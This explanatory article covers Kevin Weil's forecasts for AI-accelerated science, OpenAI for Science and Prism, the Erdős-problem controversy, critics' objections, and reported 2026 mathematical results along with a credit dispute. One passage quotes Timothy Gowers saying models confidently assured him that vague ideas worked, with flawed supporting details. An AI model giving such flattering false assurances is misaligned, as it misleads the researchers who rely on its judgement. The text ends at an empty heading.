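# Kevin Weil's forecasts for AI-driven scientific discovery and OpenAI for Science

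## What Weil and OpenAI forecast, and their reasons

Kevin Weil, a technology executive, ran OpenAI for Science. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up the group in September 2025 to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). Over the next six months, Weil forecast that AI would change the way scientists work within about a year, and that it could fit 25 years of scientific progress into five. OpenAI published more cautious forecasts about when AI would begin to make discoveries. The group lasted less than eight months. The deadline for the earliest of its forecasts was November 2026, and the deadline for the most ambitious is 2030.

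### Weil and his group

Weil studied mathematics and physics at Harvard and began a doctorate in theoretical particle physics at Stanford, but left with a master's degree. In Accelerate Science Now's March 2026 podcast interview, *Kevin Weil (OpenAI)*, he said he had feared working for forty years without changing anything. Particle theorists can wait decades for a collider that tests their ideas, while a programmer can reach a million people the next day. He later held senior product jobs at Twitter and Instagram, helped found Facebook's Libra cryptocurrency, and became a president at the satellite company Planet Labs. He joined OpenAI in 2024 as chief product officer.

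Weil announced OpenAI for Science on X on 2 September 2025. Weil (2025) wrote that he wanted it to create "the next great scientific instrument", by which he meant an AI platform that would speed up discovery. He planned to hire a few leading academics who were enthusiastic about AI and good at explaining science, and to pair them with AI researchers. By March 2026 the team employed working mathematicians, physicists and biologists, who helped to improve the models on problems from their own subjects. It also built software for scientists. Weil wanted the group to try a few ambitious research projects itself, partly to learn what its users needed, but he hoped to see 100 outside scientists win Nobel Prizes with OpenAI's technology.

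The group's main product was Prism, which OpenAI released on 27 January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026) describes it as a free online workspace for writing papers in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics and physics. OpenAI had bought a LaTeX editor, Crixet, and added GPT-5.2 to it. The model could revise a draft, look for related papers or turn a photograph of a whiteboard diagram into code.

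Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) confirms that Weil left on 17 April 2026. In his farewell post, which appears in WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company*, he gave as his reason that OpenAI for Science "is being decentralized into other research teams". OpenAI decided to close Prism and moved its staff of about ten to Codex, the company's coding product. A spokesperson said the break-up would bring the science work into the groups that develop models, products and infrastructure, according to Quartz, which also described it as part of a wider retreat from side projects ahead of a possible stock-market listing. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* adds that OpenAI wanted to combine Prism and other applications in a single "super app".

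OpenAI continued to cover science, and in November 2026 it started a blog for researchers with *Our new blog for science*. Weil founded Warp Sciences, which is building an automated laboratory for drug chemistry, as Stanciuc reported in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (2026).

### Reasoning models and agents

Weil's forecasts rest on two fairly recent kinds of system. One is the reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in many steps before it answers. Earlier models began to answer at once. In *AI for Mathematical and Scientific Discovery*, a public lecture on 4 March 2026, Weil (2026) traced the change to o1, which OpenAI released in late 2024. Given a hard question, o1 could try several approaches, look for similar problems with known solutions, or start from a simplified version. Weil said that GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems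 on the AMC, an American high-school mathematics competition, in mid-2024, and that o1 solved 74% some months later. The extra steps use computing power while the model answers, so the same model can often do better if it runs for longer.

An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web search, to carry out a task over many steps. In a16z speedrun's *OpenAI's Kevin Weil on the Future of Scientific Discovery*, a talk to start-up founders, Weil described giving Codex a difficult programming job at bedtime and letting it work for ten hours. An agent can also use a laboratory as a tool. One in his lecture designed experiments on protein production, sent them to robots and used the measurements to plan the next round.

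### The forecasts

Weil made his two best-known forecasts in the OpenAI Podcast episode of 20 November 2025, *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead*. He made two more in a January 2026 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, from which The Decoder took its headline, *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. OpenAI set out its own expectations in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025).

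| Forecast | Who, where and when | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| AI "capable of making very small discoveries" in 2026 | OpenAI, 6 November 2025 | End of 2026 |
| Systems that can make "more significant discoveries" in "2028 and beyond" | OpenAI, 6 November 2025 | From 2028, with no end date |
| "25 years of scientific research and scientific discovery in five years instead" | Weil, OpenAI Podcast, 20 November 2025 | 2030 |
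| "profound changes in the way that science is done" in mathematics, theoretical physics and computer science, and the beginnings of such changes in the life and physical sciences | Weil, OpenAI Podcast, 20 November 2025 | 20 November 2026 |
| "2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering" | Weil, *MIT Technology Review*, January 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Scientists who do not use AI heavily "in a year" will be "missing an opportunity" to think better and faster | Weil, *MIT Technology Review*, January 2026 | January 2027 |

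OpenAI also set targets for AI research itself, an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The "25 years" line began as a goal. On the podcast, Weil asked whether OpenAI could help scientists achieve it. When the host asked what the world would look like in five years, Weil called the question "so hard" and answered with the twelve-month forecast. OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs*, the page for an event that December, uses the word "ambition". At a Cisco conference on 3 February 2026, Weil still said "if", but added that success would mean having "the technology and the science of 2050" in 2030, as Buntz reported in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* (2026). By the March lecture, he called it "very plausible". It is fair to hold him to that wording, but not to treat the earlier remarks as a promise.

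Weil was more guarded about major discoveries. He told *MIT Technology Review* "I don't think models are there yet" when discussing game-changing findings. About three months earlier, he had deleted a post that presented old solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as new ones by GPT-5. In March he noted that no model had solved a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize for each, but he did not expect that to take very long. He thought models were "definitely not there yet" on founding a new field, as Einstein did with general relativity. He gave no date for either achievement.

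OpenAI drew a similar distinction in its January 2026 report, *AI as a Scientific Collaborator*. The company believed that GPT-5.2 could already, in many cases, make discoveries by combining known methods, but that no current model could invent a new kind of mathematics, as Newton did with calculus. It placed discoveries that apply the tools of one field to another between these two levels. It already saw modest examples of such discoveries and expected more important ones in the near future.

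### From barely possible to indispensable

Weil's case rests mainly on a pattern he says he saw repeatedly at OpenAI. At first a model cannot do a task. Then it succeeds 5% or 10% of the time, and only enthusiasts use it for that task. Six to twelve months later it succeeds 60% or 80% of the time, and people cannot imagine doing the task without it. His main example was mathematics, where models had gone from school tests to competition problems and then to a few open research questions in about three years. He told the start-up founders that frontier science was now in the middle phase.

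This is hard to dispute as a record of results on particular tests, but it is a weaker basis for forecasting the pace of science. People remember the abilities that took off, and a list of successes does not show how many others stayed at 5%. Weil also said on the podcast that however capable a model is, it will have a low success rate on questions at the edge of its ability. A model may master today's hard problems within a year and still leave scientists with harder ones.

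Weil's most frequent precedent was software. In Latent Space's *Prism* (2026), a podcast from the day of Prism's release, he recalled that a programmer who relied heavily on AI at the start of 2025 was an early adopter, while one who did not by the end of the year was probably falling behind. OpenAI's announcement of Prism made the same comparison and predicted "a comparable shift in science" for 2026. Better models were only part of the explanation, and Weil told Latent Space that the real gain came when companies put AI inside the tools programmers already used, so that nobody had to copy code back and forth. Prism was an attempt to do the same for scientific writing, and its closure three months later casts some doubt on this part of the argument.

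A more basic problem with the comparison is that a programmer can run new code in seconds, while a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow. The host of the OpenAI Podcast asked whether the life sciences would end up with far more predictions than anyone could test. Weil replied that models could narrow the search to the most promising candidates, so fewer experiments would be needed, and could help with the long documents that drug regulators require. In an interview with Latent Space, he predicted that the bottleneck would move to the laboratory and that robots would relieve it by running many experiments in parallel, overnight if necessary. In fields such as nuclear fusion, a model could test ideas in simulations before anyone paid for a real test. One of his interviewers passed on a warning from Heather Kulik, a researcher at MIT, that robots would help greatly with some experimental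 problems but rather little with others, which Weil found reasonable.

His twelve-month forecast allows for the difference by predicting only a beginning in the life and physical sciences, but his five-year forecast does not allow for it. OpenAI's January report puts the average time from identifying a drug target to approval in the United States at 10 to 15 years. At that speed, a target that a model finds in 2026 would become a medicine between 2036 and 2041. For the five-year forecast to hold, either that process has to become much faster, or "the science of 2050" has to mean knowledge more than treatments. Weil's version at the Cisco conference, though, included the technology as well.

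### Acceleration without an Einstein

Weil set a modest standard for success. He defined acceleration as scientists getting more done, faster, with models than they would alone. He told *MIT Technology Review* that this did not require an "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field". A model that saves a physicist three days of calculation counts as acceleration, even if the physicist could have done the work without it.

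OpenAI's January report explains why such savings might matter. Economists have found that research productivity is falling in many fields, so it takes more people, time and money to produce the same number of insights. The report gives the example of computer chips, where doubling the number of transistors at the usual rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each generation of scientists also has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, and so specialises more narrowly.

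Weil's argument looks strongest for literature search, which needs no originality from the model. On the podcast he described an optimisation researcher who was sure somebody had already had his idea but could not find the work. GPT-5 found it in a doctoral thesis written in German, from another field (economics, Weil thought) with a different vocabulary, so a keyword search would have missed it. When Alex Lupsasca, a physicist on Weil's team, pasted in an unfamiliar equation from his work on black holes, the model identified it and pointed him to a paper. These anecdotes come from people with an interest in the product, and Weil warned that he might have some details wrong. But they describe a real obstacle that a system trained on papers from every field is well placed to remove.

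In the same episode of OpenAI's podcast, Weil also argued that science would speed up a good deal even if the models stopped improving that day, because more researchers would learn what the models could do and get more computing time. ChatGPT's strongest model was then limited to about 40 minutes on a question because of the cost of serving many users. Weil said success rates on hard problems kept rising when models ran for longer.

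His advice to scientists in the meantime was to keep trying. Suppose that a model solves a certain problem in 5% of attempts. Most people, he said, would give up "after three tries" and conclude that the model was not good enough. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

- three tries give 14%;
- ten tries give 40%;
- fourteen tries give 51%, and are the fewest that pass one half.

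Weil's own figure was a loose "ten times", which gives slightly less than an even chance of success. His larger point holds up, because three failures reveal almost nothing. Someone who at first thinks the model is equally likely to have a 5% success rate or no chance at all should still put the odds of the 5% case at 46% after three failures. By the same formula, at a 60% success rate, at least one of three tries succeeds 94% of the time, which is why the jump in his general pattern would matter so much in practice.

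In practice, a model's attempts at a problem are not independent, and a good hint can help more than a dozen repetitions. Lupsasca asked a model for the symmetries of an equation about black holes, and its answer after five minutes was that there were none. He then gave it the easier case of empty space, which it solved. When he returned to the original question, it produced the right answer in 18 minutes. He knew which warm-up to choose because he had solved the problem himself.

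The sums also leave out the work of checking answers. At a 5% success rate there are nineteen wrong answers for every right one, and somebody has to find the right one. Weil conceded this in his lecture, guessing that a model run on all of the roughly 700 Erdős problems still open might offer 200 solutions, of which perhaps 30 would be correct. Mathematicians would have to hunt for subtle errors in the other 170. He hoped that Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, would take over much of that work, but most sciences have no comparable tool.

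### What can be checked

OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries is the easiest to judge because it has a date and people can check whether a proof or formula appears in the earlier literature. However, the company did not specify how much human help would be acceptable. The forecast was also not ambitious, given that Weil said on the podcast two weeks later that GPT-5 had already proved new things and that a forthcoming paper would contain "four or five new non-trivial results in mathematics".

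The comparison with software engineering also has a date, and surveys can measure how many scientists use AI and for what. But Weil didn't say what share of scientists would have to use it for the forecast to be true. The forecast is about the use of AI, so it could come true without science moving any faster. The forecast of "profound changes" has a deadline to the day but no measure, so a number theorist and a cell biologist could reasonably disagree about whether it came true.

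The forecast for 2030 has no agreed unit for a year's progress across all of science, though some fields have partial measures, such as the number of researchers behind each doubling in chips. It still implies an average of five years' progress per year, since it fits 25 years of progress into five. If the first year brings two years' worth, which would already be a remarkable change, each of the other four must average 5.75. If progress instead grows by a constant percentage from the same start, the pace must rise by about 47% a year, and the fifth year must deliver more than nine years of progress at the old rate.

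## The first results and the critics' case

From September 2025 to April 2026, the evidence for Weil's forecasts was a few mostly modest results. Then, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The critics' remarks about what AI could not do therefore apply to the models available at the time, mainly GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

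### A better bound, but not the best one

The four examples Weil gave when he announced OpenAI for Science included a paper on quantum field theory for which GPT-5 had outlined proofs. In another, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a biotechnology company, had used a custom model to redesign proteins related to stem cells. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, had given GPT-5 measurements of nearly 1,300 substances in 150 patients with chronic fatigue syndrome and 100 healthy people. He said that in under five minutes it reached almost all the conclusions that had taken his team more than a month, and pointed to findings they had missed.

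The remaining example, which Weil listed first, is the easiest to check. It concerns gradient descent, which finds the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. For a smooth, bowl-shaped function whose slope changes at a rate of at most L, the method works with any step size below 2/L. In *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025) raised the new question of when each step lowers the function by no more than the step before. When this always holds, progress cannot stall and then suddenly resume, which might lead a user to stop too early.

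In the first version of their paper, they proved that this holds for step sizes up to 1/L and can fail above 1.75/L, which left the range between open. In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, uploaded that version to GPT-5 Pro and asked for an improvement. (Weil called the paper one of Bubeck's, but Bubeck is not among its authors.) After 17 and a half minutes the model returned a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L, which covered two-thirds of the open range. Weil described this as a 50% improvement. Bubeck described the experiment in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues. He checked the proof himself and read the model's reasoning to make sure it had not searched the web.

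A search could have spoiled the test because the human authors had already closed the gap. The second version of their paper proves the result for step sizes up to 1.75/L, which is the best possible bound because the result can fail for larger steps. For example, with L = 1 and a step size of 1.9, there is a function and starting point for which the first step lowers the function by 0.50 and the second by 1.08.

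GPT-5 Pro found a different proof. It showed that one drop exceeds the next by at least (3/(2L) − η) times a squared term, where η is the step size, so the difference cannot be negative while η is at most 1.5/L. The human proof combined three weighted inequalities to obtain the factor 7/(8L) − η/2, which stays non-negative up to 1.75/L. The model's proof was new, but it proved a weaker theorem than the one already published. Bubeck first presented it as "new interesting mathematics", but the case-study paper lists it among rediscoveries. He estimated that some experts could have done the same in hours, and most in a few days.

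### Ten "unsolved" problems

The next claim did more damage. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that one evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was looking through Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems and noticed that number 339 seemed too easy to be open. The problem comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, too many to read through for one answer. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem, and it found a published solution on the first query.

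On 11 October Bubeck posted that the model had "solved" the problem "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then searched for more such cases. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) recounts that Sellke reported solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven others. Weil repeated the news but said GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which had "all been open for decades".

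Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that he did not know about. Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied "This is embarrassing". Weil deleted his post. Bubeck, who had made a similar claim, deleted his too and said that people had misunderstood him. Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, did not believe that, and The Decoder pointed out that Bubeck had known what the model did when he chose the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". Bubeck later conceded that his posts had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion" and explained that he was excited about helping researchers find and connect what people already knew.

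On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that Bloom knew of no paper with a solution. This was weak evidence that a problem was unsolved, since Erdős scattered his problems over many publications and the solutions are just as scattered. As a graduate student, Sawhney had spent time on problem 490 before he found a solution from 1976, in a paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", did not identify the problem.

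GPT-5 was good at finding such papers. For problem 515, it found a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his problem and proves something more general in different terms. For problem 1043, it found a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper and translated the German article the remark depends on. Bloom himself said that the model's literature search was "already useful and impressive enough". Mathematicians began to post failed searches on his site as evidence that a problem really was open.

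Retrieval and discovery can be hard to tell apart, though. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a theorem about a slightly different question and added the short argument that turns it into a partial answer. Retrieval can also be mistaken for discovery. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, two computer scientists, asked GPT-5 about error-correcting codes and, after several wrong arguments, received an elegant proof. They thought it was new until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had reproduced it without giving the source. Establishing a new result therefore takes a literature search as well as a correct proof of an apparently open problem, and even experts can miss earlier work.

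### The November case studies

OpenAI published the case-study paper on 20 November 2025. Half of its fourteen authors worked at the company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil*, Weil said that most of the scientists had approached OpenAI. People are more likely to come forward when a model has helped them. OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) concedes that the cases are "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample". The cases show that a model can do certain things, but not how often.

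The paper contains four new results in mathematics, which the authors call "modest in scope". One solves Erdős problem 848. The problem is to find how large a set of whole numbers up to some large N can be if ab + 1 must be divisible by the square of a prime for every two members a and b, including when a = b. Erdős suggested that no such set is larger than the set of numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25. These numbers qualify because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is divisible by 25, and they make up 4% of all whole numbers.

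The proof had human and AI steps:

- Wouter van Doorn, commenting on Bloom's site, had used the case a = b to show that no such set can contain more than about 10.5% of the numbers.
- Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a prompt based on a comment by another contributor, Stijn Cambie. The model's idea was that a single unexpected member, one whose remainder is neither 7 nor 18, severely restricts all the others. This lowers the limit to about 5.5%.
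- If the unexpected member is even, the limit falls to 3.8%, below the 4% that Erdős's set achieves. Sawhney and Sellke dealt with the odd cases and completed the proof.

GPT-5 tried to finish the argument itself but made numerous errors. The authors describe its contribution as a key step "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics", though the step was still a new idea that they needed.

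Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge and the Collège de France, was more reserved in his chapter, writing that no model had yet made a decisive contribution to his research. GPT-5 had once proved a statement for him in 22 seconds, which he thought saved him one to three hours. But when he offered vaguer ideas, the models tended to produce assurances that the ideas worked, along with flawed supporting details.

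### A formula for gluons

In February 2026 OpenAI had a stronger example, from theoretical physics. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use amplitudes to calculate the probability of a particular collision. Each gluon has a positive or negative helicity, roughly its direction of spin relative to its motion. Physicists had often presumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if exactly one gluon has negative helicity.

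The usual argument fails when the momenta line up in a special "half-collinear" way, because it depends on a mathematical choice that then becomes impossible. This arrangement cannot occur in ordinary spacetime with real momenta, but it can in a space with two time dimensions, which theorists use to study the structure of amplitudes. The authors calculated the amplitudes there for up to six gluons, where the expression has 32 terms. In one region it reduces to a product of four factors, and GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a formula of this kind for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then proved it. The authors checked the formula by hand with the Berends–Giele recursion, an established method, and confirmed that it meets several conditions that any correct amplitude must satisfy.

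The authors were Weil, on OpenAI's behalf, and four physicists, one of them employed by the company, so the check was not independent. Two later papers build on the result: *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends it to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity, and *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) treats the half-collinear case as an exception to the general rule that these amplitudes vanish. The formula was new, whereas the papers found in October already existed. Its importance was less clear, and its authors wrote that the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory "remains to be understood".

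### Objections

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, showed how badly a similar claim could go wrong. In 2025 *Physics Letters B* published a paper by the physicist Steve Hsu, who credited GPT-5 with its main idea. Hsu wrote in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the paper might be the first of its kind in his field, and OpenAI executives promoted the paper.

The paper is about nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics, in which the law governing a system depends on the system's current state. GPT-5 proposed a test of whether such a theory is compatible with relativity. *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) showed that the test instead detects whether the theory is local, meaning that its equations add up contributions from single points in space. Local theories pass and nonlocal ones fail, whether or not they are linear.

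This matters because a local nonlinear theory can pass the test and still violate relativity. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and each has one of two entangled particles. The law for Bob's particle depends on its average spin, which is zero until Alice measures her particle. If she finds spin up, Bob's average becomes −1, and the law for his particle changes instantly. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had identified this problem 35 years earlier, but GPT-5's test leaves out entanglement.

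In his essay *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Oppenheim warned of a flood of papers that look competent but add nothing. Hsu replied there that physicists still propose such theories and that the new conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. Kajuri took a middle position in *AI's First Physics Paper*, writing that the central idea would have impressed him coming from a graduate student, but that the model had gaps in its knowledge of earlier work.

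Weil came closest to an answer in his January interview with *MIT Technology Review*. He said OpenAI was trying to give its models "epistemological humility", so that they would offer ideas for consideration instead of answers. He also suggested using a model as its own critic, but the Hsu case shows the risk of relying on that. Hsu had used separate copies of models to generate and verify each step, yet neither the models nor the peer reviewers caught the mistake. Oppenheim found that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed it too, until he prompted them about it.

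Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote the November paper, told *MIT Technology Review* that language models mostly combined existing results and that he had seen very few fresh ideas from them that would merit publication on their own. His own chapter fits that description. GPT-5 connected his team's new theorem in geometry to a classic paper on optimisation with several goals, and the team then used the connection to extend its theorem. Weil did not really dispute the point, but replied that sparing scientists the effort of solving a problem again is "an acceleration all of its own".

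Andy Cooper, a chemist at the University of Liverpool who works on automated laboratories, told the magazine that language models had not yet fundamentally changed how scientists work. His group did not use them to come up with ideas, but found them useful for directing robots. Weil had also forecast only the beginning of a change in laboratory science. The November paper contains little evidence against Cooper's view. In its main biology case, GPT-5 Pro correctly predicted that a treatment would make immune cells better at killing cancer cells, but Unutmaz's laboratory had already run that experiment.

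In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 728 "more or less autonomously", and another AI system, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean and repaired its minor errors. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, called it a milestone but estimated that only one or two per cent of the open Erdős problems were easy enough for AI to solve with minimal human help, as The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reported. That would be between 7 and 14 of the 685 problems open at the end of October. He added that many problems had stayed open for decades only because nobody had seriously tried them. He also observed that solutions tended to be less difficult or novel the more AI had contributed to them.

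In March, Weil himself guessed about 30 correct solutions, or roughly 4% of the open problems, and he expected success rates to rise quickly. The two men agreed more about what models could do than about what would follow from it.

### What divided the two sides

Part of the disagreement was about which results to count. By February 2026, AI had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column, according to Scientific American. Most of that help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof with little human input. Finding a forgotten solution counts as acceleration, which was Weil's standard, but it doesn't show whether AI can make discoveries.

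The sides also lacked a common measure of success. OpenAI reported that weekly ChatGPT messages on advanced science and mathematics grew 47% during 2025, to nearly 8.4 million, but that figure measures use, not results. Tao warned that people rarely report failures, so nobody could calculate a success rate from the published cases. In February a group of mathematicians tried a fairer test, First Proof, with ten problems they had solved but not yet published. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked at many of the AI proofs circulating that week and judged most of them bogus, though a few seemed possibly correct.

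The last dispute was over how far success in mathematics would carry over to the laboratory. A good idea there still needs an experiment, so even a much higher success rate on Erdős problems would not have settled Cooper's objection.

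## What AI discovered in 2026, and whether science sped up

In March 2026 Weil expected AI to solve a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems soon. Six months later, on 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. The evidence that research as a whole got faster is much weaker, and most of it comes from what scientists told AI companies about their own work.

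### A smooth flow that breaks down

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them for aircraft design, weather forecasts and the study of blood flow. They treat a fluid as continuous rather than as separate molecules. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether, under these equations, the speed of a fluid that starts at rest or in smooth motion can grow without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid, works against this by evening out differences in speed. Since no real fluid can move infinitely fast, such a "blowup" would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

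*Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, an OpenAI paper of more than 160 pages, proves that for every positive viscosity, a smooth force can make the top speed of a fluid initially at rest become infinite in finite time, while its total energy stays bounded. Two of the four versions of the official problem require a proof that flows always stay smooth. The other two require an example of breakdown and allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's example settles both breakdown versions, but leaves open whether a fluid can break down with no outside force.

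The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin column. It is easy to find a force that produces a given flow: choose the motion first, and call whatever is left over in the equation the force. The difficulty is to find a motion that blows up while the leftover force stays smooth. Let τ be the time remaining before the breakdown and h a fixed number between 0 and 0.01. In the core of the vortex:

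- the radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and the height like τ^(1/2 − h), so the volume shrinks like τ^(3/2 − h);
- the speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h);
- the energy, which depends on volume times speed squared, shrinks like τ^(1/2 − 3h).

When the remaining time falls by a factor of 10,000, the speed rises by a factor of slightly more than 100, but the energy of the core falls by a factor of at least 75. The speed can therefore become infinite without infinite energy.

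The harder part is the ring around the core, where the vortex joins calmer fluid. Maintaining the flow there would take a force that becomes infinite. The proof adds a series of ring-shaped pulses, which grow by drawing energy from the surrounding flow and then die away through viscosity. The pulses move momentum to where it is missing, which cancels the infinite part of the force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how it found the proof. OpenAI used an unreleased model, more capable than its GPT-6 Astra, to run groups of agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The work began on 1 September. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and found a blowup with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from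 other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

OpenAI's researchers still chose the problems, assigned different versions to different groups, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. According to OpenAI, those ideas came from the agents' own intermediate results. Humans contributed much less than they had to Erdős problem 848 ten months earlier, when mathematicians wrote the beginning and end of the proof. OpenAI executives put the method's cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), so few university departments could have tried it.

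OpenAI released the paper and the Lean proof on the day of the announcement and said it would not claim the million-dollar prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof the most important by an AI model so far, "by a significant margin".

### The dispute over credit

The evening before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, released three related proofs. The proofs show that a smooth outside force can cause blowup in the three-dimensional Euler equations, the Boussinesq system for fluids moved by buoyancy, and an equation for flow through porous material. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that they published Lean versions of their work that anyone could check. Their collaboration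 was private, and they used both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

Buckmaster also published a statement, alleging that OpenAI had heard of their progress before it started work and had then followed the route through an outside force, which hardly anyone else was trying. The two had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He wrote that he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and did not get an answer. By his account, OpenAI proposed that he alone write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result, and Sébastien Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Buckmaster refused. He also wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether it had used his data, and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

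Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Bubeck told reporters OpenAI's proof owed nothing to Buckmaster and Alpöge and that the company "did not use their prompt or models or proof". OpenAI confirmed that a rumour had prompted its effort, but said it realised only later that the rumour was about them. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that it had offered them a joint announcement. It acknowledged that they were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. OpenAI also said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

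The two accounts agree that the rumour came before the proof. The similarity of method is weaker evidence of copying than it first appears, because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach over several years, the official problem statement allows an outside force, and OpenAI says it gave its agents all four versions. Howlett found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method to the pair's, while Bubeck said that its Euler proof was entirely different. Outsiders cannot check what was in the training data, which matters to any scientist who puts unpublished ideas into a company's model. The next morning, Buckmaster himself wrote in a post that Scientific American quoted that there was "a far bigger story" in what the models could now do.

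### Other discoveries, and the laboratory

In October OpenAI followed with results on four more subjects: the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the Kakeya conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The Kakeya conjecture is about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that no method can solve certain logic problems dramatically faster than trial and error. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis came the next month.

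The models also contributed to theoretical physics. OpenAI's *Science* page presents a candidate lattice definition of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and most of their forces. A lattice is a grid of points that stands in for continuous space and time, and physicists use it for calculations where their usual approximations fail. GPT-6 Astra helped turn the idea into a detailed proof.

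Weil's forecasts were about AI in general, and other companies' models also contributed to notable discoveries in mathematics in 2026. Alpöge used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine noted. This was the old conjecture that a system of polynomial formulas that passes a simple test can always be reversed by other polynomial formulas. He and Buckmaster also relied partly on Claude for their Euler proof.

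AI produced nothing comparable in biology. Agents running on GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, analysed data from mouse brains, but analysing existing measurements can only produce hypotheses about how a brain works, which researchers still have to test in the laboratory.

Weil launched his next company, Warp Sciences, in October 2026 with $215 million to try to remove this obstacle. Stanciuc reported that the company's premise is that AI needs robotic laboratories to produce data. It is starting with drug chemistry, which is a sensible choice. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, said in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories can run "mostly some chemistry experiments" and that work with animals is much harder. He also said these laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. The company may therefore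 speed up the search for promising molecules without shortening the animal studies and clinical trials that follow.

### How scientists use AI

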